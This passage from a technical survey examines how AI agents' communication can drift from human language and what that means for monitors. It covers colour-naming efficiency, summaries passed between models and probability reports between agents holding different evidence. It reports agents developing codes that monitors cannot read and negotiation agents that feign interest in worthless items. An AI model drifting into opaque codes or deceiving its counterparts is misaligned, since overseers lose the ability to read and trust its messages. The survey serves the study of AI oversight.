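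In June 2017, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers had adjusted their model. Later coverage was more excited. International Business Times' *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* said that Facebook had reportedly shut the system down after it started using a made-up language. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), one Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The chatbots' transcripts contained lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me", which resemble the repetitions in Lee and colleagues' translation chain. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM contacted the journalist whose article had publicised the transcripts, and in its *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI* he agrees that Facebook had reprogrammed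 the agents to use English and had not shut them down.

A less famous result in the paper matters more for monitoring because it shows that agents can be dishonest in ordinary English. The agents that kept using English sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up.

### Drift in language models

All of these experiments used small networks that had seen little English by today's standards. They are still a standard reference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), for example, cites Lee and colleagues for the claim that agents that start with natural language can drift from it when trained to cooperate. Newer studies cover parts of the same problem.

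Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, trained a language model to play both sides of a two-agent conversation. In some tasks, each agent held part of the evidence for a question. The program generated many conversations and trained the model on the best ones, using this score:

R = R_task − λ₁ R_token + λ₂ / R_loss.

R_task measures the quality of the answer, R_token measures the length of the conversation, and R_loss, which is meant to keep the messages readable, is low when the original model assigns the conversation a high probability. On one set of questions, the best version scored 74.2 out of 100 with about 55 tokens per conversation, while untrained agents debating in ordinary language scored 25.9 with about 544 tokens.

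This large improvement occurred with a readability term in place, but the term works much like Lee and colleagues' language-model penalty and has the same weakness. It rewards probable English regardless of what the agents use it to mean. Chen and colleagues also used one model for both agents and trained it on selected conversations, so their results don't show what would happen to two separate models under policy-gradient training.

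The length term also pushes the model toward terser English. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained a small model to turn structured data into sentences and penalised it for length. The model then left out optional "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on the context. The omissions spread to similar constructions that had not appeared in training. A penalty for departing from the original model slowed the change. Dropping "that" rarely makes a sentence much harder to read, but the model did it without being told to write tersely.

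The closest recent counterpart to the translation chain may be a single model's chain of thought. The model writes its reasoning, reads it back, and is often rewarded only for the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of reward sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Supervised training does set a limit, because it ties the model to a fixed body of text.

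They then trained three small models on school mathematics, using both methods. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reward-based training was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised training. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model discovers new behaviour. Their conclusion fits the results, but the evidence comes from three models and one dataset.

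Separately trained copies of Llama were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reward-based training than after supervised training, as were those of Gemma. This qualifies the earlier finding that models from the same family can partly read each other's codes. Carmeli and colleagues' models had received no further training, and a monitor from the same family may lose its advantage once the agents are trained further.

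Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this as a warning that readable reasoning may cost performance. The proof is weaker support for that than it sounds. They define drift as

LD(π) = E_x[D_KL(P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

which measures how improbable the model π makes the reasoning and answers that people would give to a prompt x. People sometimes answer wrongly. A model that wrote perfect English and never made a mistake would therefore have infinite drift under this definition. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning followed by correct answers would mean that the words had changed their meaning. But a model could also write the sound English argument that people rarely find.

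The experimental evidence on this trade-off is mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1's developers, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. In Lee and colleagues' chain, the constraints improved both readability and performance.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) instead describes a way to test the words themselves. The procedure shows agents the same events, checks whether they apply a term the same way, and lets them reason only with terms that pass. Repeating the test can reveal when a meaning has shifted. The procedure reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. However, Lee and colleagues' two translators would probably have passed such a test with "punk", because they agreed on its meaning. The test would have to include the monitor to protect it.

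## Colour names and the information bottleneck

Human languages leave out information too. English speakers use "blue" for many shades they can tell apart, and some languages have no separate word for blue at all. Colour is a useful test case because researchers have good models of how people perceive it, so they can estimate how much a language's colour words convey and compare that with the most that any vocabulary of the same complexity could convey.

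### What a colour word conveys

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, applied the information bottleneck, the trade-off between brevity and relevance, to the World Color Survey. In this survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English data for the same chips and modelled naming as follows:

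1. The speaker has a chip c in mind, but not with perfect precision. Their meaning M is a probability distribution over colours that peaks at c and falls off with perceptual distance.
2. The speaker chooses a word W with probability q(w|m). For each language, the researchers estimated this from how often people gave that name to that chip.
3. The listener hears the word and averages all the meanings it could express, weighted by how likely each one is given the word. The result is the listener's interpretation M̂.

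The complexity of a language is I(M;W), the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is I(W;U), where U is the colour itself. Accuracy can also be written as

I(W;U) = I(M;U) − E[D(M‖M̂)],

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the listener's distribution is from the speaker's and is zero when they match.

A language with one colour word would have zero complexity and zero accuracy, while one with a separate word for each chip would have a complexity of about 7.4 bits, given the researchers' estimate of how often people need to mention each colour. Between these extremes, minimising I(M;W) − β I(W;U) for each value of β traces a curve of the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity. Accuracy can never exceed complexity, because of the data-processing inequality, so for any β up to 1 the best language has only one word.

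### How close languages come to the limit

Zaslavsky and colleagues found the best-fitting β for each language and measured how far the language fell short of the optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18 bits, at a β of about 1.03. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones. The average difference between them was 0.18 on a scale from 0 (identical naming) to 1 (unrelated naming), compared with 0.47 for an earlier theory that measures complexity by the number of colour words.

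To test whether almost any sensible set of colour words would do this well, the researchers shifted each language's categories around the colour circle, producing 39 artificial variants per language. The real language achieved a better trade-off than all of its variants in 93% of cases, and a better one than most of them in the rest.

A second worry is circularity, because the researchers used the same kind of naming data to estimate how often people need to refer to each colour. They therefore tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. The shortfall was still only 0.24 bits when they assumed people need to refer to all colours equally often.

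The theory's one clear error is predicting that the simplest vocabularies should have a word for yellow. The simplest real ones mainly distinguish black, white and red, though they still lie close to the curve.

The optimal vocabularies also have blurred boundaries, and some colours have no dominant name. Speakers of Agarabi, for example, agree less on what to call blue than speakers of Dyimini, although both languages have six main colour categories. A monitor therefore cannot conclude that a code has broken down just because a word is used inconsistently.

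### Neural networks with 1,024 words

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, tested whether networks would develop similar vocabularies without any pressure to be efficient. Two networks played a referential game with pairs of the 330 chips, and the speaker saw only the target chip. The training signal depended only on success, and the speaker had 1,024 symbols, more than enough to name every chip separately.

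In all 60 successful runs, the networks' codes came close to the theoretical limit. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, within the human range. Naming every chip separately would have taken 8.4 bits, since all chips were equally likely in this game.

More complex codes than the networks developed could have succeeded more often in the game. The researchers also built codes by grouping similar colours with a clustering algorithm, and these could reach 100% success at every difficulty level. At the hardest level, perfect success took 5.39 bits, while the best pair of networks used 2.50 bits and succeeded 95% of the time.

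Chaabouni and colleagues suspected that the discrete channel kept the codes simple, so they varied how discrete it was during training. In one version, the speaker always sent a single symbol and learned by REINFORCE, the reward-only method used in the translation chain. In the others, it sent a blend of symbols, and a temperature of 1, 5 or 10 controlled how evenly the blend was spread. After training, every speaker sent single symbols.

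The fully discrete version produced the simplest codes. Complexity increased with the temperature, and at a temperature of 10 the codes were also clearly inefficient, meaning they were less accurate than codes of that complexity can be. But discrete training failed more often, so the researchers ran it 180 times and each of the other versions 60 times.

This is a drawback of the smooth training channel that helped Foerster and colleagues' agents learn. Even if the final messages are discrete, a monitor may have to interpret a more complicated code. The experiment did not test agents that keep exchanging continuous messages after training, as language models with a latent link do.

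### Three goals in one objective

Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, made the trade-off an explicit part of training. Their method, the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB), has agents send vectors, but only from a fixed-size list called a codebook:

1. The speaker's network turns its input x into a bell-shaped distribution over possible vectors and draws one at random.
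2. It finds the codebook vector c that is nearest to this draw and sends it.
3. The listener uses c to choose an action y, while a separate decoder uses c to reconstruct what the speaker observed.

Training adjusts both the networks and the codebook to maximise

λ_U E[U(x,y)] − λ_I E[D(m_x‖m̂_c)] − λ_C I(x;c).

- **Utility**, U(x,y), is the reward for the task.
- **Informativeness** is high when the decoder's reconstruction m̂_c is close to the speaker's meaning m_x. The second term penalises any mismatch, whether or not it matters for the task.
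- **Complexity**, I(x;c), is the number of bits the message carries about the input.

The three λ weights set how much each goal counts. The last two terms are hard to calculate exactly, so the program uses the squared reconstruction error and an upper bound on complexity instead. It also adds terms that keep the codebook vectors close to the speaker's draws.

For a monitor, this channel is between text and unrestricted vectors, because the messages are vectors but the monitor can list all of them and record when the speaker uses each one.

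### Two words that fit only one task

Utility and informativeness can favour different codes. Suppose a sender reads the temperature of a tank, which is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. The receiver must sound an alarm at 10 or 40. The sender needs only two words, "fine" for 20 and 30, and "alarm" for 10 and 40.

Now suppose the receiver must instead turn on a heater below 25 degrees and a cooler above. "Fine" could mean 20, which needs the heater, or 30, which needs the cooler. "Alarm" has the same problem, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess. The words "cold" (10 and 20) and "hot" (30 and 40) would work for the new task but be useless for the old one.

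Each code carries exactly 1 bit about the temperature, but not the same bit. The table compares them with sending no message and with naming each temperature. The error is the squared error of the receiver's best guess at the temperature, as a share of the error with no message. The scores use success at the alarm task as utility, with λ_U = 1 and λ_C = 0.1.

| Code | Alarm task | Heater task | Error | Bits | Score, λ_I = 0 | Score, λ_I = 1 |
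|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Fine", "alarm" | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| "Cold", "hot" | 50% | 100% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Four words | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Rewarding informativeness shifts the best code from one that fails when the task changes to one that names all four temperatures and works for both tasks. But if the penalty per bit were 0.75 instead of 0.1, "cold" and "hot" would score best, at −0.45, even though they don't help with the alarm. So rewarding informativeness does not guarantee that a short message will contain the information needed for a particular task.

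*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a passenger guides an inattentive driver. The words "straight" and "veering" can keep the car on a straight road, but they don't distinguish left from right.

### What changing the weights did

Raising the complexity weight λ_C reduced the number of signals in use. In the colour game, the agents had 330 signals available but used only five at low complexity in the 2025 study. In a navigation game, where the speaker had to direct the listener to a point on a map, each signal came to cover a larger area and the listener ended up farther from its target.

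Starting with a large codebook still helped in the navigation game, where agents with 100 signals did better than agents with nine at the same complexity. According to Tucker and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2022), this was true even below 3.2 bits, where nine signals would have been enough. VQ-VIB agents with 100 signals also performed nearly as well as agents that could send any vector, so a limited set of messages provided most of the benefit of vectors in this simple game.

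Raising the informativeness weight λ_I made agents learn faster and earn more reward. Its effect on the code depended on the agents' design. For agents that sent unrelated symbols in the colour game, the code's complexity rose from about 2.3 to 3.0 bits as λ_I went from 0 to 1. VQ-VIB agents reached about the same informativeness at every setting.

The 2025 study also tested whether informativeness helps agents with kinds of object they have never seen. The agents played a referential game with photographs from a set of 25,000, and the researchers left some kinds of object out of training to use as a test. A higher λ_I led to more signals with more specific meanings, such as "donut" or "horse", and to better results on the new objects.

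The researchers measured how closely the agents' codes resembled English by comparing the distances between messages with the distances between vectors for English words. For VQ-VIB, the match was best when the messages were about as informative as people's English labels for the photographs, and it got worse as the messages became more informative. A monitor who wants a code that resembles English may therefore need to limit how much it conveys.

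Tucker and colleagues generally kept the utility weight λ_U at 1, so its effect shows mainly in runs where they set the other two weights to zero. In the colour game, agents trained this way settled on a narrow range of codes. These codes differed from human languages by an average of 0.42, on the same scale as before, compared with 0.16 for agents trained with all three terms. They fell short of the theoretical limit by 0.11 bits, compared with 0.03.

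A monitor could also use the codebook to guess the meaning of an unfamiliar colour signal from its neighbours. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, found that the distance between two VQ-VIB signals explained 97% of the variation in the distance between the colours they stood for, compared with 76% for unrelated symbols.

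### How far the colour results reach

An efficient colour vocabulary can still omit most of the detail. Human languages name colours nearly as accurately as the complexity of their vocabularies allows, but that complexity is low. In any of these languages, a single colour word is not enough to identify one exact chip.

Efficiency also depends on what the speaker has to convey and how often. For colours, Zaslavsky and colleagues could base this on perception research and naming data. A language model may instead have to convey a half-finished proof or a ranking of possible causes, and the colour studies do not show how close English comes to the limit for those. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025) finds a tendency toward efficient compression in language models, which are not trained on the bottleneck objective. This result also concerns colour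 naming and does not show how well words can express a model's intermediate computation.

A vocabulary with as many words as a human one need not have human meanings. For example, a two-word vocabulary of "fine" and "alarm" groups the coldest temperature with the hottest under "alarm". Efficiency does not guarantee a resemblance either. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports many highly efficient colour vocabularies that are unlike any human one.

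VQ-VIB's colour codes resembled human ones, but only as names for single colours. *CtD* (2026), a paper on compositional codes, notes that Tucker and colleagues did not measure whether their agents could combine signals into larger meanings, and that the colour game did not require it. A monitor could learn from such a game which colours each signal names, but not what a sequence of signals would mean.

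## Summaries written by one model for another

A model that summarises a patient's medical records for another model has to choose among thousands of facts, whereas a colour name has to convey only one colour. No one has a complete list of meanings to compare the summary with, so He et al. looked for a way to score a summary against the document it came from. In their pipeline, the model that writes the summary (the writer) sees both the document and the question that the second model (the reader) has to answer from the summary.

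### Scoring a summary against other documents

A useful summary should be much more likely to come from its own document than from another one. "The patient has a history of illness" could come from almost any medical file, so it reveals little about the file in question. He and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the mutual information between document and summary:

Î(X;Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ log p(zᵢⱼ|xᵢ) − log( (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ|xₗ) ) ].

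- N is the number of documents, M is the number of summaries per document, and zᵢⱼ is the j-th summary of document xᵢ.
- p(zᵢⱼ|xᵢ) is the probability that a model writes exactly this summary when it has the right document. It is the product of the probabilities of the summary's tokens.
- (1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ|xₗ) is the average probability of the same summary over all N documents, including the right one.
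- The difference between the two logarithms shows how far the first probability exceeds the second. The outer sums average this over all the summaries.

The model sees the question every time, so a summary gets no credit for repeating it.

Suppose there are three patient files and one summary of each. The middle columns give the probability of each summary, in billionths:

| Summary | From file A | From file B | From file C | Average | Own file ÷ average | Bits |
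|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of A: "Heart attack in 1989" | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| Of B: "Has a history of illness" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Of C: "Allergic to penicillin" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.58 |

The estimate is the mean of the last column, 0.97 bits.

He and colleagues found that the smallest models sometimes gave nonsense a high probability. In most experiments they therefore took the probabilities from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, of a different family than the model that wrote the summary. Changing this scoring model shifted all the estimates by a constant amount but left the trends the same.

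### Why the score cannot exceed log N

The summary of file C has the highest score possible with three documents, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average over the N documents includes the right one, so it is at least 1/N of the summary's probability under that document, and the ratio can't exceed N. A full copy of file C would also score 1.58 bits.

He and colleagues used 20 documents from each of their three main question-answering datasets. Their score measures how well a summary identifies its document among those 20, so it cannot exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits (3.0 nats). That is only slightly more than the 3.7 bits that Zhong and colleagues measured for an average token of a short story. A summary of a hundred tokens can carry far more than 4.3 bits about its document.

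He and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which is too strong. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) had already shown, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, that the same formula gives a lower bound, which falls short whenever the true value is above log N. They also describe an upper bound, which leaves the right document out of the average. In the example, this raises the score for file A from 1.32 to 3.32 bits. For file C it gives infinity, because neither of the other files could have produced the summary. The upper bound is therefore least helpful for the summaries most affected by the log N limit.

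Another estimator would not easily solve the problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that without assumptions about the data, no high-confidence lower bound from N samples can grow faster than ln N. He and colleagues' estimator would need about a billion documents to produce an estimate of 30 bits.

The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 writers reached the ceiling on medical records, and writers with only 3B parameters reached it on financial reports. Once two summaries reach the ceiling, the estimate cannot show which one retains more. Bits per token, the estimate divided by the summary's length, can still rise. If a summary at the ceiling becomes half as long and still identifies its document, its bits per token double, even if it has lost half its facts.

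### Larger writers and larger readers

The five datasets were records of 20 fictional patients (LongHealth), company financial reports (FinanceBench), research papers (QASPER), chat histories (WildChat) and web pages (FineWeb). The models that wrote the summaries came mainly from the Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models that read them ranged from a 1B Llama to a 405B Llama and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers on the first three datasets. On the other two, the researchers measured how well a Llama model could predict the reference answer.

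Replacing a 1.5B Qwen-2.5 writer with a 7B one made the answers 1.6 times as accurate and the summaries 4.6 times as concise, with 5.5 times as many bits per token (5.4 in the version He and colleagues published at ICLR). Most of the gain in density came from shorter summaries, since the total measured information rose by only about 20% (5.5 / 4.6 ≈ 1.2), though the ceiling may hide a larger increase.

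The 7B model uses almost five times as much computation per token, but it wrote so many fewer tokens that total computation per summary rose by only 1.3%. Larger Llama models, however, wrote longer summaries of chat histories than smaller ones did.

GPT-4o answered questions about the medical records 4 percentage points more accurately when it read summaries written by 7B or 8B models than when it read the full records. Here too, a lossy summary was more usable than the original.

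Enlarging the reader from 70B to 405B helped less, improving accuracy by at most 12% on medical records and 1% on financial reports, compared with 60% for the larger Qwen writer. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a blog post about the work, explains that even the largest reader can't recover information the writer never provided, which is an instance of the data-processing inequality.

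The comparison is somewhat unfair to reader models, because it compares enlarging small writers with enlarging readers that were already large. Readers also improved a lot between 1B and 8B. But when the researchers fitted a statistical model to many pairs, the writer's model family mattered most, then the writer's size, then the reader's size. Making the writer larger may also stop helping at some point. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a check on 20 samples found that GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano performed comparably as summarisers.

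He and colleagues also built a simple research pipeline and tested it on 20 tasks. The reader turned each task into eight web searches, the writers summarised the results, and the reader composed a report from the summaries. With 3B writers and GPT-4o as the reader, the reports scored 99% as high as those GPT-4o produced from the unsummarised search results, for 26% of the GPT-4o API fees. With 14B writers, they scored 102% as high for 28% of the fees.

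These savings exclude the writers' own computation. The "accuracy" here is a rating of the report's quality, and GPT-4o, the frontier model in the comparison, dates from 2024. Larger readers consistently produced better reports, unlike in the question-answering tests, probably because planning and composing a report is harder than finding a fact in a summary.

### Where the information goes missing

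He and colleagues sorted the writers' errors into three types and gave an example of each from the medical records:

| Error | Share of writers' errors | Question | In the summary | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 36.3% | When did doctors first diagnose the patient's heart disease? | October 1995 | 1989 |
| No answer | 33.3% | What heart procedure did he have in May 1995? | Treatment for urinary infections in 2020 | An artery-widening procedure and a stent |
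| Missing details | 30.4% | Where had another patient's cancer spread? | Brain, lymph nodes and unspecified "multiple metastases" | Brain, lungs, liver, heart, lymph nodes, muscles, bone |

English could have conveyed all three answers in a few words. The records were already in English, so the writer could have copied the relevant lines. Only the third type of error looks like too much compression. In the first two, which make up about 70% of the errors, the writer misread the file or picked the wrong part of it. (The prompt also told the writer not to answer the question directly, which may have encouraged some omissions.)

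Two further tests suggest that length was not the main constraint. When He and colleagues asked for three, six or nine sentences, accuracy and measured information hardly changed. When they let a 405B reader put follow-up questions to a 3B writer, the second round added information that the writer had left out but could put into words, while the third round added none.

The estimator would probably miss many of these errors. All three faulty summaries name the patient, so each is far more likely to come from the right file than from any other and could score close to the maximum without answering the question. He and colleagues found that higher measured information went with better predictions of the answer on web pages (a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, where lower perplexity is better). But larger writer models did better on both measures, so this doesn't show that the better of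 two summaries by the same model would score higher.

A newer experiment more clearly separates the effect of the writer from that of the medium. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. The designer of each game wrote a note of at most 300 characters stating all its rules. A test model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with the note and 0.6% without it, so 300 characters of English were enough to convey what the model needed.

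Eight agents then played one attempt each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with its full history had after four attempts. Yibo Liu also tried letting each writer see the complete record of earlier attempts, while the next player still got only 300 characters. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of what the chain had lost. The share of the rules stated in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%.

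Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. Some rules only become apparent over several attempts, so a writer who has seen one attempt and a short note can't work them out. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Stronger models also lost information, but in harder games, which qualifies He and colleagues' advice to use a larger writer.

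The software around the models can lose information too. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes systems that trim text to fit a budget before the next model reads it, or drop a finding that an agent has not yet passed on. A monitor who reads the first model's full output may therefore see facts that the next model never received.

None of this shows that English can carry everything a model might send without loss. He et al.'s experiment used documents that were already text, so it cannot measure how much a model loses when it puts its internal states into words. In their blog post, they suggest "communicating features, not text" as a next step, but their results give little evidence that text limited these pipelines.

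### Whether a denser summary helps a monitor

He et al. recommend that developers optimise for information density. A shorter summary at least takes a monitor less time to read. There is also no sign that the summarising models used a private code, because readers did no better with summaries from their own model family, unlike the models that invented codes in Carmeli et al.'s experiment.

But the study did not test whether people understand the summaries. A model graded the answers, and the research pipeline's "readability" score applies to the final report, not to the summaries the models exchanged.

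A summary that is efficient for a model may be hard for a person to understand. The reference answer to the question about the May 1995 procedure is "PTCA + stent in RIVA". A language model can probably interpret this, but a human monitor without medical training would need to read that doctors widened a heart artery and inserted a small tube to keep it open. For a reader who knows the abbreviations, this explanation adds length but no information about the patient, so it would probably lower the bits per token. Training a writer to maximise bits per token could therefore teach it to omit the explanation that the monitor needs.

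A monitor may also need to answer a different question from the reader's. The prompt limited writers to what the reader needed for its question, so a summary for a billing query could properly leave out a dangerous prescription. On web pages, He and colleagues also tried summaries written without a particular question. These tended to work better for creative tasks, such as writing a poem about the page, which suggests that writers can leave out useful details even when they are given the task.

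A monitor could understand every word of a summary and still miss the most common error. "First diagnosed in October 1995" is clear, but nothing in the sentence shows that the right year is 1989. The monitor needs the original file to find the mistake, and checking it takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save. A direct test would give people and models the same summaries, written by small and large models, then ask the reader's question and an oversight question, such as whether the patient received an unsafe treatment. Giving some participants the original file as well would show how many errors the others miss when they see only the summary.

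## Reports between agents that hold different evidence

The model that summarised a patient's records had the whole file, but agents in a team may each hold only part of the evidence, so none of them could write a complete summary. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) distinguish three requirements for communication between such agents. The type of message must be able to carry the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilisation). Chu and Shen could usually tell which requirement had not been met, because they recorded every message and used tasks small enough to calculate the right answer exactly.

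### Two truthful reports of 50%

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, and the delivery is independent of the order. Each agent reports the probability that the two match:

| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
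| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both reports are correct, because whichever type of connector an agent sees, the other connector is the same type half the time. But the reports are identical in all four cases, so neither agent learns anything from exchanging them. If the agents instead exchange the types they saw, they know the answer.

Chu and Shen measure this with the reporting loss:

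Δ_P = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

Y is the answer, S is what all the agents know, U is their private evidence and P* is the list of exact probabilities they would report. As in the theorem that Anchan and Sen cite, the difference between the two terms is how much the lowest achievable log loss rises when the reports replace the evidence. For the connectors, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the reports lose the whole bit (0.693 nats). Both statements are honest, well calibrated and in plain language, but a monitor reading them could not tell whether the customer got the right part.

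Probability reports do suffice in some tasks. In one, a machine is either faulty or sound, each of three agents has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection result. The sensors' errors are independent given the machine's state. If O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds the agents report and O_S is the odds from the inspection alone, then

joint odds = O₁ × O₂ × O₃ / O_S².

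The division is necessary because every report already includes the inspection, so multiplying the reported odds counts it three times. If the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, it gives odds of 3 to 1. When two sensors agree with the inspection and one disagrees, the agents report fault probabilities of 87.5%, 87.5% and about 56%. The formula gives odds of 7 × 7 × (9/7) / 9 = 7, or 87.5%, which is the exact answer. Averaging the reports would give 77%, and multiplying the odds without the correction would give 98%. With corrected pooling, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 matched the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

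The same method did badly on a longer version of the connector task, where the capacity and temperature rating also had to meet the customer's requirements. Pooling got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the specifications themselves got all 60. Always answering "no" would do about as well as pooling did, since only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible and "no" is right for the other 46. Pooling exact reports does no better than that.

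Chu and Shen then varied the reporting loss across nine settings of another task, from zero to a full bit. For Qwen 27B, the extra loss from pooling was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in all nine. In three of the settings, the full evidence left the same uncertainty about the answer, so differences in difficulty can't explain the fit. The formula is a theorem, so the result is a test of the model, and it shows that Qwen 27B reported and read evidence accurately enough for the theory to predict its performance. The 9B model was not accurate enough, and its errors in estimating probabilities and reading evidence sometimes made the measured penalty rise as the theoretical loss fell.

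### Probabilities exchanged over several rounds

The reporting loss applies when each agent reports from its own evidence alone. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents who take turns can sometimes do much better, because a probability can reveal the evidence behind it.

Suppose the chance of some event is

0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂,

where each b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first agent sees b₁ = +1 and reports 70%. It would have reported 30% for −1, so the second agent can infer b₁. It combines this with its own b₂ = −1 and reports 55%, the correct answer given both facts. If the agents had only said whether they thought the event likely, both would have said yes, whatever b₂ was. In the connector example, further rounds would not help, because the first report is 50% for either type.

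The method depends on the reports being calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. An agent that exaggerates its confidence, or leans towards what it has just heard, can make the next agent infer the wrong evidence. When Shi and colleagues had pairs of language models solve mazes, each model with half the map, stating probabilities was mostly no more useful than naming a move. Correcting the reports with a small network trained on past mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. Some of this gain came from knowledge of the mazes, where the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left worked about as well as the network.

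### Asking before answering

Agents can exchange facts instead, but then the sender has to know which ones matter. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists, for each of K error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code has appeared. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it doesn't know which entry to send.

Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves that a one-way message needs a number of bits proportional to K. The argument runs roughly as follows for a sender limited to K/10 bits:

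1. The sender has at most 2^(K/10) different messages.
2. Each message determines what the receiver would answer for every possible code, so it amounts to one complete guess at the table.
3. Only a small fraction of tables resemble any one guess. For large K, at least half of all possible tables differ from every available guess in a quarter or more of their entries.
4. For those tables, the receiver gets a randomly chosen code wrong at least a quarter of the time. Its overall error rate is therefore at least one in eight.

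If the agent with the code sends the first message, it needs log₂ K bits (rounded up) to identify the code, and the reply needs one more. The total is 7 bits for a table of 64 entries and 11 bits for a table of 1,024. The bound applies to any message format, including a vector from a sender that doesn't have the question, although a vector has ample room for a small table.

Chu and Shen gave the agents 64 tokens for all their messages and used tables of 16 and 64 entries. Asking first got 100 of 100 cases right with both Qwen models. A fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit, without knowing the code, got 74 right. Only seven entries fit, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so the reader had to guess in the rest. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage of asking came from learning what to send.

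The models were worse than the fixed rule at filling a one-way message. Qwen 27B sent an average of 4.9 entries and Qwen 9B only 2.8, compared with the software's recommended maximum of five.

Asking first also fails when a model doesn't send the question. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges and ended up with 35 correct answers, two fewer than with the fixed rule. Qwen 9B made this mistake less often, but in 17 of 18 such errors its reader gave a probability of 0 or 1 without having received the question. A monitor who read the messages would easily notice the missing code, unlike one who saw only the confident answer.

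Omissions are harder to spot when no one knows what should have been included. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on 65 decisions written in ordinary language. In one, agents choose where to evacuate people, and only one of them knows that a dam is about to release water. The facts they all have point to the wrong choice, and nobody tells them that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

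On a subset of 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7%. Their score rose to 92.6% when the researchers made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. A monitor that reads only the discussion can't find a fact that no agent mentions, so it would also need to see what each agent knew.

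### A complete table and a wrong answer

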